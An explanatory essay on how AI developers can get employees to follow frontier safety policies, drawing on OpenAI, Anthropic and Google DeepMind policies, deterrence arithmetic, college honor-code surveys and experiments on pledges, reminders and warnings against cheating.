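# Getting AI company staff to follow safety policies: shared norms versus enforcement

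## What AI company staff are asked to obey, and four ways to secure it

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes about how it will test, secure and release its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Nine specified when to run tests, nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight gave them for stopping development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to write, publish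 and comply with such a framework.

Companies write their safety policies as promises about what "we" will test, secure and not deploy. In practice an engineer runs the test, often close to a launch date, and can skip it, do it badly, or keep quiet about a colleague who did it badly. Outsiders mostly cannot see any of this. So a policy's effect depends largely on whether a few thousand employees carry it out, and the question is what makes them willing to, or makes them do it even when they are unwilling.

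### What the policies ask of individuals

Most of the duties fall into four types: running the tests on time, limiting access to the model weights, escalating incidents, and delaying a release that is not ready.

Testing involves the most paperwork. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment and compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. They must test the model at its strongest settings, using a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the score comes close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal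 use poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analyzed.

Deadlines like these can make testing worse. Anthropic at first wanted a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Its teams have to pass a "safety case review", in which they show that they have found the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. The news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that since version 3.0 this applies to large internal rollouts as well as outside releases, once a model reaches certain capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches those levels,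 so staff have to do some of the work when the danger is only predicted.

Staff must also follow rules on access to model weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI therefore gives staff only the access their jobs require, and it logs and reviews how they use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds encryption, approval by more than one person, and screening and regular training for employees and contractors. For a researcher, this mostly means inconvenience, such as waiting for a second approval or refusing to lend a login to a colleague in a hurry.

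In August 2026, OpenAI gave its staff an unusually precise order on escalation, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams when they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Employees who are unsure therefore have to stop, and do not have to prove that the danger is real. By contrast, the general rule in the Preparedness Framework allows any employee to raise a concern about a violation but does not require anyone to do so.

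Holding back a release costs the company more than any other duty. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has adequate safeguards, and at the "Critical" level it is to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days after its announcement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still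 on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

Some Astra training continued under the new controls while many other workloads stood still. Whether OpenAI complied with the framework's call for a halt depends on whether the controls it drew up in those weeks amount to a Critical standard, and the framework leaves that judgment to the company. If they do not, OpenAI slowed down where it had promised to stop. This account is OpenAI's own, though the delays were evidently real and the company described their cost as great. OpenAI has since taken a stricter position in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would then be on hold by default, and the developer would have to justify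 proceeding.

Few employees have a vote on these decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the CEO or someone the CEO names decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, although a board committee can review the decision and the board may reverse it. At Anthropic, the CEO decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind added a section on governance in April 2026, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticized as thin and heavily reliant on internal judgment. Ordinary staff supply the evidence leaders use to decide whether to go ahead with a release, which is one reason a badly run test matters so much.

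### Four kinds of breach

It helps to separate the ways in which people break these rules, because a remedy that suits one can be useless against another.

A slip is a step that someone meant to take but forgot. For example, an engineer updates a model without realizing that the update requires new tests, or a manager leaves a contractor's access open after the project ends. Slips happen even at companies that take their policies seriously, and Anthropic has published a list of its own shortfalls. Nobody gains from a slip, so threats of punishment do little to prevent one. Checklists, reminders and some assurance that people can safely admit mistakes probably help more.

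In a knowing shortcut, by contrast, the employee understands the rule but decides that the launch matters more. They might run an evaluation at weak settings and file it as complete, or approve an access request without reading it. They usually mean no harm, and may be right that nothing will go wrong this time. Most of the discussion of norms and penalties below concerns people in this position.

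Malicious insiders want to steal the weights or tamper with a model. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard at the time had to withstand, reasoning that the few employees capable of theft did not change the overall risk much. It now recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, the whole industry have controls that apply even to the CEO and stop even an insider with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.

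Finally, leaders themselves can depart from the policy, either by quietly overriding it or by rewriting it. GovAI, an AI governance research center, recalls in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic instead commits to delay in two situations: when it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. In other situations, it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making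 important decisions.

Under the current policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate trust. Rewriting the policy through such a procedure does not formally violate it. But an employee who took the job because of the old promise may still feel that it was broken, and may take the remaining rules less seriously.

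### Four tools

Companies have four main ways to secure compliance. They overlap, and most companies use some of each.

Culture programs include training, codes of conduct, pledges and the example that managers set. They aim to make people want to follow the rules, and they work largely through norms, which are shared expectations about behavior. Descriptive norms are what people think others do, and injunctive norms are what they think others approve of. The two can differ. For example, a researcher may believe that everyone on the team approves of thorough testing but skips part of it in the week before a launch.

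Enforcement usually means monitoring with penalties, where the company looks for breaches and punishes them. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state in which it keeps logs of all critical development work and uses AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, human or AI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promise "appropriate and proportional" corrective action when they substantiate a report, but neither company's policy specifies the penalty for a given breach.

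A whistleblower channel lets staff report breaches, either inside the organization or to an outside body such as a regulator. Anthropic's staff can report by name or anonymously, and a board member is among those who receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff need a way to bypass their bosses when leaders are the ones departing from the policy.

Peer reporting means telling the organization about a colleague's breach. It is separate from the reporting channel, since a company can easily open a hotline that nobody calls. Whether colleagues think it right to report one another is a matter of norms.

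Legitimacy and crowding out also affect whether these tools help or hinder each other. Legitimacy is employees' belief that those who set the rules are entitled to do so and apply them fairly. A vice president who skips a review that every engineer has to pass weakens that belief. Crowding out happens when introducing a fine, a reward or a check reduces a moral or social motive, as when day-care centers began to fine parents for late pick-ups and more parents came late.

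### The deterrence sum

The standard way to think about penalties is a piece of arithmetic. A penalty deters a breach when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

In an invented example, a shortcut gains an engineer 10 units but loses them 100 if the company finds out, so it is worth taking unless the chance of detection is above 10%. Five colleagues each have a 30% chance of seeing it. If a colleague who sees it reports it 10% of the time, each has a 3% chance of exposing the engineer, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. The shortcut is then not worth taking. If witnesses report only 2% of the time, each colleague's chance of exposing the engineer drops to 0.6%, the chance of detection drops to about 3%, and the shortcut is well worth taking.

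The rule, the penalty, the number of colleagues and the 83% chance that at least one of them sees the shortcut are the same throughout. Only the willingness to report changes, and the tipping point is at about 7%. A norm can therefore supply the detection that punishment needs, even at a company that relies on punishment.

If the company raised the penalty instead, it would need a penalty of about 340 at a 2% reporting rate. An employer cannot do much worse to someone than dismissal and the loss of unvested shares, and colleagues may well report less if they expect the result to be ruinous. Random audits are more promising, since auditing one shortcut in ten would reach the threshold by itself if the audits never missed. Logs can serve as the audit for shortcuts that leave a trace in them.

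Security rules can also work against peer reporting. If tighter access means two colleagues can see the shortcut instead of five, detection at the 10% reporting rate falls to about 6%, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile again. Anthropic made roughly this kind of trade in July 2026. It had been sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Because some of the contents are highly sensitive and the company is growing, it now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, which still leaves many potential objectors, but fewer than before.

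The model assumes that witnesses act independently. People tend to keep quiet when others do, so it probably overstates the chance of detection. It hardly applies to accidental violations, which offer no gain to weigh against the penalty. An insider who stands to make more than 100 from stolen weights would steal them even if detection were certain, so the company has to rely on making the theft impossible. Leaders are also hard to deter, because they usually control the penalty.

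The sum also leaves out conscience. Suppose the engineer's own reluctance to break the rule is worth 12. That exceeds the gain of 10, so the engineer complies with nobody watching. The company then brings in checks and penalties, but witnesses report only 2% of the time, so the expected penalty is 3. If the engineer's reluctance stays at 12, the checks add a little to it. If the checks reduce it to 5, the total against the breach is 8 and the engineer takes the shortcut. At a 10% reporting rate, the total would be 19 and the engineer would still comply. On these made-up numbers, when checks weaken the engineer's conscience, weak enforcement is worse than none but strong enforcement still works.

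## College honor codes: what surveys of cheating found

An engineer who runs a safety test alone, with a launch date close, is in much the same position as a student who sits an exam with no supervisor in the room. Some American colleges deliberately put students in that position through an honor code, a student-run system of pledges, unsupervised exams, student juries and some expectation that students will report cheaters. Researchers have compared colleges with and without codes since the 1960s. Their surveys bear on how far a norm can replace checking and how often witnesses report violations, two questions that the deterrence calculation left open.

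### How a traditional code works

A student at a traditional code school signs a pledge not to cheat, either once on arrival or on each piece of work. The professor hands out the exam and leaves. A student who sees someone cheating has to act, and at the stricter schools has to report it. A panel of students decides whether the accused is guilty. The Virginia Military Institute and Washington and Lee University expel students found guilty, but most schools are milder. According to Stanford Magazine's *Reviving the Honor Code* (1997), a cheater at Stanford could expect to be suspended for a quarter, pay $100 and do 40 hours of community service. The offense stayed permanently on the student's confidential file, and the student usually failed the course.

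Honor codes have four usual features: a pledge, unsupervised exams, student-run hearings and a duty to report cheating. Few schools have all four. William & Mary, which adopted the first code in 1779, does not require students to report each other, and Georgetown in the 1990s had an honor system but kept supervisors in its exams. Donald McCabe, the Rutgers business professor who ran most of the surveys below, counted a school as having a code if it had two of the features and some of a third. Estimates of how many schools have codes depend heavily on the definition. McCabe guessed in 1997 that about 100 did, while *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2024) cites an estimate from the same decade of more than 1,000.

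Honor codes differ most in the duty to report. *Navigating the Toleration Clause* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2025) distinguishes two obligations that schools often treat as one: a non-toleration clause, which requires a witness to act in some way, and a reporting requirement, which requires the witness to go to the authorities. Rollins College treats failure to report within ten class days as an offense in itself. Students at the University of Georgia pledge not to tolerate dishonesty but face no penalty for keeping quiet. At Hamilton College a witness has to act, but tapping a pencil on the desk during the exam can be enough.

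### What students admitted

William Bowers surveyed almost 6,000 students on 99 campuses and reported in 1964 that those at schools with honor codes cheated less. In *Academic dishonesty* (1993), McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of them with codes, and found the same pattern. They found it again when they repeated the study five years later.

*Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) cites McCabe's finding that 23% of students at schools with traditional honor codes admitted serious cheating on a test in the past year, compared with 45% at schools without a code. Cheating was therefore common even at schools with codes. At nine state universities, the share of students who admitted serious test cheating rose from 39% in 1963 to 64% in 1993.

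The figures below come from McCabe's 1999 survey, as reported in Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report*. According to the university's *Assessment Guide Report Demographics Preliminary Survey Report*, the sample included 957 students from schools with honor codes, 967 from schools without them, and 101 from Kansas State, which had just introduced a looser "modified" code.

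| Students who admitted doing this at least once | Code schools | Kansas State | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying on a test without the other student's knowledge | 15% | 21% | 26% |
| Copying on a test with the other student's knowledge | 8% | 17% | 20% |
| Using forbidden notes in a test | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Getting questions or answers from someone who had taken the test | 33% | 43% | 53% |
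| Working together when told to work alone | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Falsifying lab or research data | 28% | 25% | 22% |

The gap is proportionally widest for copying with the other student's help, which takes two people who both think it acceptable. Code schools did slightly worse on falsified data, the closest thing here to an engineer who runs an evaluation at weak settings and files it as complete. They did better in the 2005 round of the survey, when 11% of students at code schools admitted to falsifying lab data, compared with 21% elsewhere. But the rate at Duke University, a code school, was also 21%.

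Ruderman and Kiss (2006), in *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University*, found that only 3% of Duke students had falsified data in research, as opposed to coursework. They suspected that many students saw no point in reporting honest results in course labs because they thought the instructor wanted a known answer. If that is right, a company should worry that staff who are generally honest may not be honest in safety tests they consider a formality.

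### Norms or detection?

McCabe and Treviño also found that students cheated less if they thought a peer would report them or expected a harsh penalty, the two parts of deterrence discussed earlier. But the descriptive norm, meaning students' belief about whether other students cheated, predicted cheating best, as Merhar and colleagues note in their history.

Some of this correlation must run in the other direction. A student who cheats has a motive to think that everybody does it, and probably has friends who do. On campus after campus, McCabe found one group of students who believed there was no cheating and another who believed it was rampant. So the correlation probably overstates how much seeing others cheat leads students to cheat.

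The 1999 survey offers a better clue. Students at code schools copied in tests roughly half as often as students at schools without a code, yet about the same share rated the chance of getting caught as low or very low (49% at code schools, 48% at the others). Students at code schools were also only a little less likely to call the penalties light (12% against 18%). If codes worked mainly by making detection more likely, students at code schools would probably have rated the chance of getting caught higher.

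Detection may still matter at schools with honor codes. Students at traditional code schools take exams unsupervised, yet they think they are about as likely to be caught as students elsewhere. Classmates or professors may be making up for the missing supervision. Half of the respondents at code schools expected a professor who suspected cheating on an exam to report it, against 31% at schools without a code. The most natural reading is that codes keep the chance of detection about the same, and that the rest of the difference in cheating comes from norms or from the kind of student who enrolls.

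McCabe studied at Princeton under its honor code in the early 1960s and later talked to about a hundred of his classmates. Only one knew of even an attempt to cheat. The conversations seemed to confirm that the threat of dismissal had been a main reason for their honesty.

Student juries also combine norms with penalties. At Stanford in the 1990s, students who admitted cheating could choose between the dean and a panel of students and faculty, and the penalty was likely to be the same. In the 1995–96 school year, no one given the choice chose the panel. The dean was usually quicker, but a student member of the committee that reviewed the system said that students were also very afraid of other students finding out. For them, their peers' disapproval was itself a punishment that depended on detection.

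In 1999 McCabe, Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield examined students' accounts of why they did or did not cheat. Students at schools with honor codes were less likely to make excuses for cheating and more likely to talk about integrity and their community. This fits the view that honor codes work through shared norms, although students who have signed a pledge may simply have learned to talk this way.

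Two colleges in the 1993 study were the clearest exceptions to the link between honor codes and honesty. The school with the least cheating had no code, and a school with a hundred-year-old code had some of the most. Merhar and colleagues attribute such cases to culture, saying that some schools without a code had made honesty a serious shared concern, while students at some schools with old codes had never taken them to heart. By 2005 McCabe had surveyed more than 100,000 students. In a lecture reported by Perry (2005) in *Research examines cheating*, he told professors at Notre Dame that he had once expected honor codes to explain cheating on every campus, "but I was wrong". He now put more weight on a school's "cheating culture", meaning how common cheating was and how far students accepted it. He thought cheating rose steadily from the first year to the last because students learned this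 culture over time.

In his lecture, McCabe gave "culture" some definite content, although the word can become a name for whatever the other variables fail to explain. He said that students were more likely to cheat when they saw professors ignore cheating, because they then expected neither to be caught nor to be punished much. Similarly, a manager at an AI company who signs an evaluation report knowing that the team skipped part of the evaluation weakens both the norm and its enforcement.

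### How many students report a cheater

Very few students report classmates who cheat, and far fewer do so than say they would. At Duke in 2000, a third of students said they would turn in a classmate for cheating. Of the 64 students in that survey who had witnessed academic dishonesty, one had reported it, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Honor survey reveals flaws* (2000). In 2005, 34% of Duke's upperclass students thought it likely they would report a cheater, but only 3% had ever done so. Among first-year students, 11% had reported someone in high school.

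Reporting rates at other schools were somewhat better. In the 1999 survey, 36% of students at schools with honor codes had seen cheating on a test and 6% had reported someone, compared with 56% and 5% at schools without codes. That works out to about one witness in six reporting at code schools and one in eleven elsewhere. These are generous estimates, since many witnesses saw several incidents and some of the reports may have been about other kinds of cheating.

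These reporting rates can be applied to the earlier example of the engineer with five colleagues, where a shortcut stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 10%. If one witness in six reports, the chance is about 23%, so the shortcut isn't worthwhile. At Duke's rate of one in 64, it is about 2%, and the engineer has almost nothing to fear from colleagues. Whether an informal system deters shortcuts can therefore depend on the reporting rate, which no company is likely to know for its own staff.

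Students are even less willing to report friends. Even at schools with honor codes, 91% said they were unlikely to report a close friend. Evaluation teams at AI companies are small, and their members may work together for years, so the answers about friends are probably a better guide to how these teams would behave than those about classmates in general.

Students' stated willingness to report cheating can also change while the honor code stays the same. At Stanford, 26% of students said in 1961 that they would report others for cheating, compared with 8% in 1976 and 35% in 2003, according to Stanford Magazine's *Honor, Then and Now* (2012). The magazine warned that the three surveys differed in format and response rates, but those differences probably don't explain all of such a large change.

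Professors resemble company staff more than students do, because they are employees with a duty to enforce the rules, but they don't report much cheating either. About 80% of the faculty in McCabe's surveys had seen or suspected cheating, and 57% had never reported any. Duke's faculty handbook requires professors to take suspected cases to the judicial affairs office. Of the Duke professors who had observed cheating in the previous two years, about 15% had done so, around 40% had reprimanded the student, and about a third had changed a grade. Similarly, managers who quietly correct a breach in their own team may stop it, but the company doesn't learn how often such breaches happen.

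*Dishonesty in academic environments* (McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, 2001) found that stronger requirements for students to report cheating generally went with more reporting and less cheating, but that a campus's overall culture of integrity seemed to matter more. McCabe had earlier backed mandatory reporting as a deterrent. By 2005 he was telling professors that it was a mistake to harp on it and that students should have a range of options, such as alerting the instructor to a problem without naming anyone.

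The history that Merhar and colleagues collected mostly supports his change of mind. The University of Virginia dropped its non-toleration clause in 1979 because nobody could enforce it. Reporting fell at first and then recovered. A search of 335 schools in the 1990s found none that enforced such a clause. Some students at the service academies admitted they would rather pretend to have seen nothing than risk an honor violation for failing to report. The duty to report perversely gives a witness who has not come forward a reason never to do so.

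Defenders of the reporting clause say that students who run their own honor system should also have to enforce it, and that a known duty makes it easier to report a classmate, which most people find shameful. Leaders of West Point and the Air Force Academy told a Senate committee in 1994 that their clauses were essential. The Naval Academy, which lets midshipmen decide whether to report, said at the same hearing that it gained more without one. Duke took a middle course in 2006, when it replaced its "obligation to report" with an "obligation to act". Students there must now speak to the cheater, warn the instructor anonymously or make a formal report.

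OpenAI's general rule is weaker than any of these because it permits staff to raise concerns about violations but does not require them to. Requiring them to report would probably change little unless they already thought reporting was right. A duty to act, with several acceptable ways of acting, seems more likely to work.

People may also be more likely to report a violation when someone asks them about it. Yachison and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which students saw a peer cheat on an exam. Only 9% reported it unprompted, but 63% did when the experimenter asked them directly. People who won't volunteer a colleague's name may still be unwilling to lie about it, so a company might learn much more by routinely asking each member of a test team whether anyone skipped a step than by waiting for calls to a hotline.

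### Modified codes

Large universities have trouble sustaining a traditional code, which seems to need a close community. The University of Maryland designed an alternative in the late 1980s, after three of its administrators went to study Virginia's code in 1986. They admired the students' role but concluded that automatic expulsion distorted the hearings, according to the university's *Student Honor Council History*. Under Maryland's modified code, students judge cheating cases and campaign for honesty among their peers, but professors can still supervise exams, and the code doesn't forbid students from tolerating cheating. A student found guilty may receive a grade marked with an "X" and can have the mark removed by studying ethics.

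McCabe based his case for modified codes on the 1999 survey of more than 2,100 students on 21 campuses. Three were large state universities with modified codes, nine were private colleges with codes, nearly all traditional, and nine were schools with no code. Cheating was least common at the private colleges with codes, more common at the universities with modified codes, and most common at the schools with no code. McCabe and Gary Pavela, the law and ethics specialist who had drafted Maryland's code, presented this as the first real evidence that a code could work on a big campus.

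Three universities is a small sample, and Kansas State is a poor test of what honor codes do. Kansas State University's *Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* places the 1999 survey in the first year of the university's honor system. Students had lived under the code for a few months at most, yet they already admitted to less test cheating than the average at schools without one. Either they were more honest to begin with, or the difference is noise. With 101 respondents, sampling error alone is about eight to ten percentage points in either direction for the more common offenses.

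In a 2013 study by Schwartz, Tatum and Hageman, 758 students at colleges with a traditional honor code, a modified code or no code read eight scenarios of possible cheating. Students at traditional-code schools judged the behavior more dishonest than students at the other two kinds of school did, and were more likely to say they would report it. The researchers concluded that modified codes may be less effective than earlier research had suggested.

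The disagreement is partly about what to measure. McCabe counted admitted cheating, while Schwartz and colleagues asked for moral judgments and intentions, and the Duke figures show that an intention to report is a poor guide to actual reporting. A modified code like Maryland's also leaves out the duty not to tolerate cheating, so a large increase in willingness to report would be surprising. The code could still reduce cheating in other ways, for instance if students take verdicts from other students more seriously. On present evidence, modified codes probably reduce cheating somewhat, though less than traditional ones, but neither side has separated the effect of the code from other differences between campuses.

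Most AI companies that tried an honor code would be closer to the modified model, because they will not give up logs and audits for a pledge. But they currently lack the equivalent of what McCabe valued most, students' ownership of the system. The engineers who run the tests have little say over the rules or over what happens to someone who breaks them.

### Honest codes or honest students?

All of these comparisons are weaker because nobody assigned students or colleges to codes at random. McCabe and Treviño began their sample with 33 institutions that had taken part in a 1988 conference on honor systems at Princeton, and these colleges presumably already cared about cheating. Traditional codes are also most common at small and medium-sized private colleges. Students also choose where to apply, and McCabe thought that codes attracted honest students and that students with strongly pro-cheating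 attitudes looked for schools without them.

McCabe also estimated that between 60% and 80% of students arrive undecided and wait to see what the local rules really are. If that is right, selection alone cannot explain the survey results. But this is his impression, and checking it would require a study that follows the same students from before they enroll.

Self-reports are the other difficulty, because students at code schools may be more ashamed to admit cheating. One partial check is to ask students what they have seen others do, which is easier to answer. In the 2005 survey, 23% of students at code schools had seen someone cheat on a test at least once, against 42% at schools without a code. This agrees with the self-reports. But at some code schools, witnesses who kept quiet have also broken the rules, so they have a reason not to admit what they saw.

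The form of the survey matters too. In Duke's 2005 survey, 10% of the 81 students who answered on paper admitted copying on a test without the other student's knowledge, compared with 5% of the 1,293 who answered online. McCabe suspected that students doubted the anonymity of web surveys. The paper group was tiny, but the difference is proportionally as large as the gap between schools with and without codes. An AI company that uses its own system to survey staff about shortcuts should expect them to underreport.

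Duke also has the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It introduced a new honor code in 2003. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of students who admitted unauthorized collaboration fell from 45% to 29%, and the share who got test questions from someone who had already taken the test fell from 24% to 8%. Ruderman and Kiss called some of the declines suspiciously steep. When they asked McCabe, he told them that only two other code schools had taken part in the survey in both years. The school that had run a similar campaign saw an almost identical drop, and the other saw a smaller one. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison covers only three schools.

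Not every study found a gap between schools with and without codes. Merhar and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Hall, who found that having a code did not by itself deter cheating, and a 2007 study by Arnold and others, in which students at code schools did not admit to significantly less cheating. Codes probably reduce cheating where students and faculty take them seriously, but by less than the surveys suggest. Experiments that assign pledges or supervisors to some exams and not others can give a firmer answer, but only about the effects of those individual measures.

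A company with a public reputation for safety may attract people who would follow the rules anyway, and it benefits from this selection even if its policy changes nobody's behavior. But that benefit is easily lost. Merhar and colleagues report that students who arrive believing in a code turn cynical when they find that nobody follows or enforces it, and that codes are hardest to sustain in large institutions. AI developers are growing fast, and some have already rewritten promises that attracted their staff.

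In 1996, McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield also examined whether the effect of a college honor code lasts into working life. They surveyed 318 alumni of two colleges, one with a code and one without, about unethical behavior in their jobs. Those who reported the least had lived under a code at college and now worked for an organization with a strong code of its own. With only two colleges, other differences between them could explain the result, and the answers are again self-reports. If the result holds, hiring scrupulous people is not enough, because their behavior also depends partly on whether their new employer takes its own code seriously.

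## Pledges, reminders and exam proctors put to the test

Only experiments can show whether an honor code itself makes anyone more honest, as Barnard-Brak and Paton argued in *Experimental Design to Examine the Effectiveness of Honor Codes* (2012). A researcher can give half a class a pledge to sign, a reminder of the rules or a threat, and then count the cheaters in each half. An AI company could also adopt these measures at almost no cost by adding a sentence to a form.

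### Moral reminders and signatures

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2008. Their 229 participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, and two people chosen at random would receive $10 for each grid solved. Some participants kept the worksheet and reported their own score, so they could lie without being caught. Before the task, half of the participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the other half listed ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, the book group claimed an average of 4.22 grids and the Commandments group 2.77. Both groups solved about 3.1 when the experimenters could check the worksheets, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

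Policy recommendations to President Obama included the result before anyone had directly repeated the experiment. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated it in 25 laboratories, using a protocol that the original researchers had checked. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. Those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original study had found 1.45 fewer, so the replication rules out an effect close to that size.

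Research on signatures has a similar history. Most forms ask for a signature at the end, after people have given any false answers. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the end, which looked like greater honesty because drivers have a reason to understate their mileage.

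*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants, which found no benefit from signing first. For the last study, all five original authors joined the team and repeated their first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. There was plenty of cheating to prevent, since between 23% and 56% of people in the comparison groups cheated, depending on the study.

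Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had average odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before anyone signed, a gap that proper random assignment would almost never produce. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog whose authors check published behavioral research, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the blog published evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too.

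A company therefore has no good reason to expect more honest evaluation reports from moving the signature line. But Kristal and colleagues tested only where the signature goes, and explicitly made no claim about honor codes or oaths in general.

### Pledges against threats

In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) compared a promise with a warning in the final exam of a free online algorithms course for engineering students in India. The top scorers got an interview for a Microsoft Research internship. Some students saw no extra message, some had to type out a promise not to visit other websites or get help, and some had to type out a warning that cheaters could face penalties such as losing their course account.

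The researchers did not rely on confessions. They checked the written answers for plagiarism and put the exam questions on a website of their own, with a button that pretended to reveal the answers, and recorded which students came looking. (Two students copied a sentence about cowbirds from an ornithology journal, the top search result for a phrase in the question.)

In the first exam, with 404 students, 34% cheated with no message, 25% after the promise and 15% after the warning. The warning clearly reduced cheating, but with only around 130 students per group, the promise's effect could have been anywhere from zero to a reduction of about 20 percentage points. In a second exam with 199 students, the warning again reduced cheating, from 26% to 13%, though the statistical evidence was weaker, and the promise had no detectable effect.

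The pattern was similar among 2,124 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They could earn a $1 bonus by correctly guessing facts about a website the instructions told them not to visit. The warning cut cheating from 42% to 18% among Indian workers and from 19% to 10% among Americans. The promise made no significant difference in either country.

The promise did make cheaters less likely to admit cheating. At the end of the task, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the site. Among Indian workers who had, 38% of those who saw no message admitted it, compared with 10.5% of those who had typed the promise. Among Americans the figures were 20% and 7%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. This strengthens the suspicion that shame about confessing explains part of the gap in the campus surveys.

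Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suspected that a promise means less on a screen than on paper. People click through terms of service without reading them, and may feel little guilt about breaking a promise they made the same way. The researchers did not test a paper version, but their conjecture would apply to most companies, which collect policy sign-offs on screen.

Appeals to honor have worked better in other experiments. *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, by Fendler, Yates and Godbey, describes one from 2012 in which Mark Bing and colleagues checked business students' homework for cheating. They found it in nearly half of the assignments when students had received no message, in about a quarter after either a reminder of the honor code or a warning, and in about 12% after both. The reminder worked as well as the warning, and adding either one to the other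 seemed to halve the remaining cheating. If that holds elsewhere, a company can benefit from using both.

Fendler and colleagues' own experiment involved 203 finance students who took the same supervised final exam in two rooms. In one room, the answer sheet carried an honor statement, which every student signed. Neighboring students had questions that looked identical but had different correct answers, so copying could be detected. By the usual statistical standard, 18 of 102 students in the honor-statement room counted as having copied, against 24 of 101 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. By the strictest standard, the numbers were 10 and 22, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. But the experiment compared two whole classes, which may have differed in other ways.

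Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence for reminders. They ran two randomized studies of unsupervised exams at a Chinese university, using questions that students could not solve without cheating, so any correct answer revealed cheating. According to edCentral, the first study used a midterm quiz in an introductory psychology course, with a little over 80 students per group. Before starting, one group read the university's policy, one read about real cases of cheating, one read about the consequences, and one read nothing. All three reminders reduced cheating. The University of Toronto's education school, OISE (2023), where one of the researchers works, reports overall cheating rates of 52% without a reminder and 24% with one. In a companion study of supervised exams, cheating fell from 68% to 55%.

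There are two likely reasons a sentence about exam policy succeeded where the Ten Commandments failed: it names the rule the student is about to break, and it suggests someone is paying attention. Fendler and colleagues concede that the sudden appearance of an honor statement may have frightened their students. If so, some of what looks like conscience in these experiments is deterrence, which would fade once people learned that nobody was checking.

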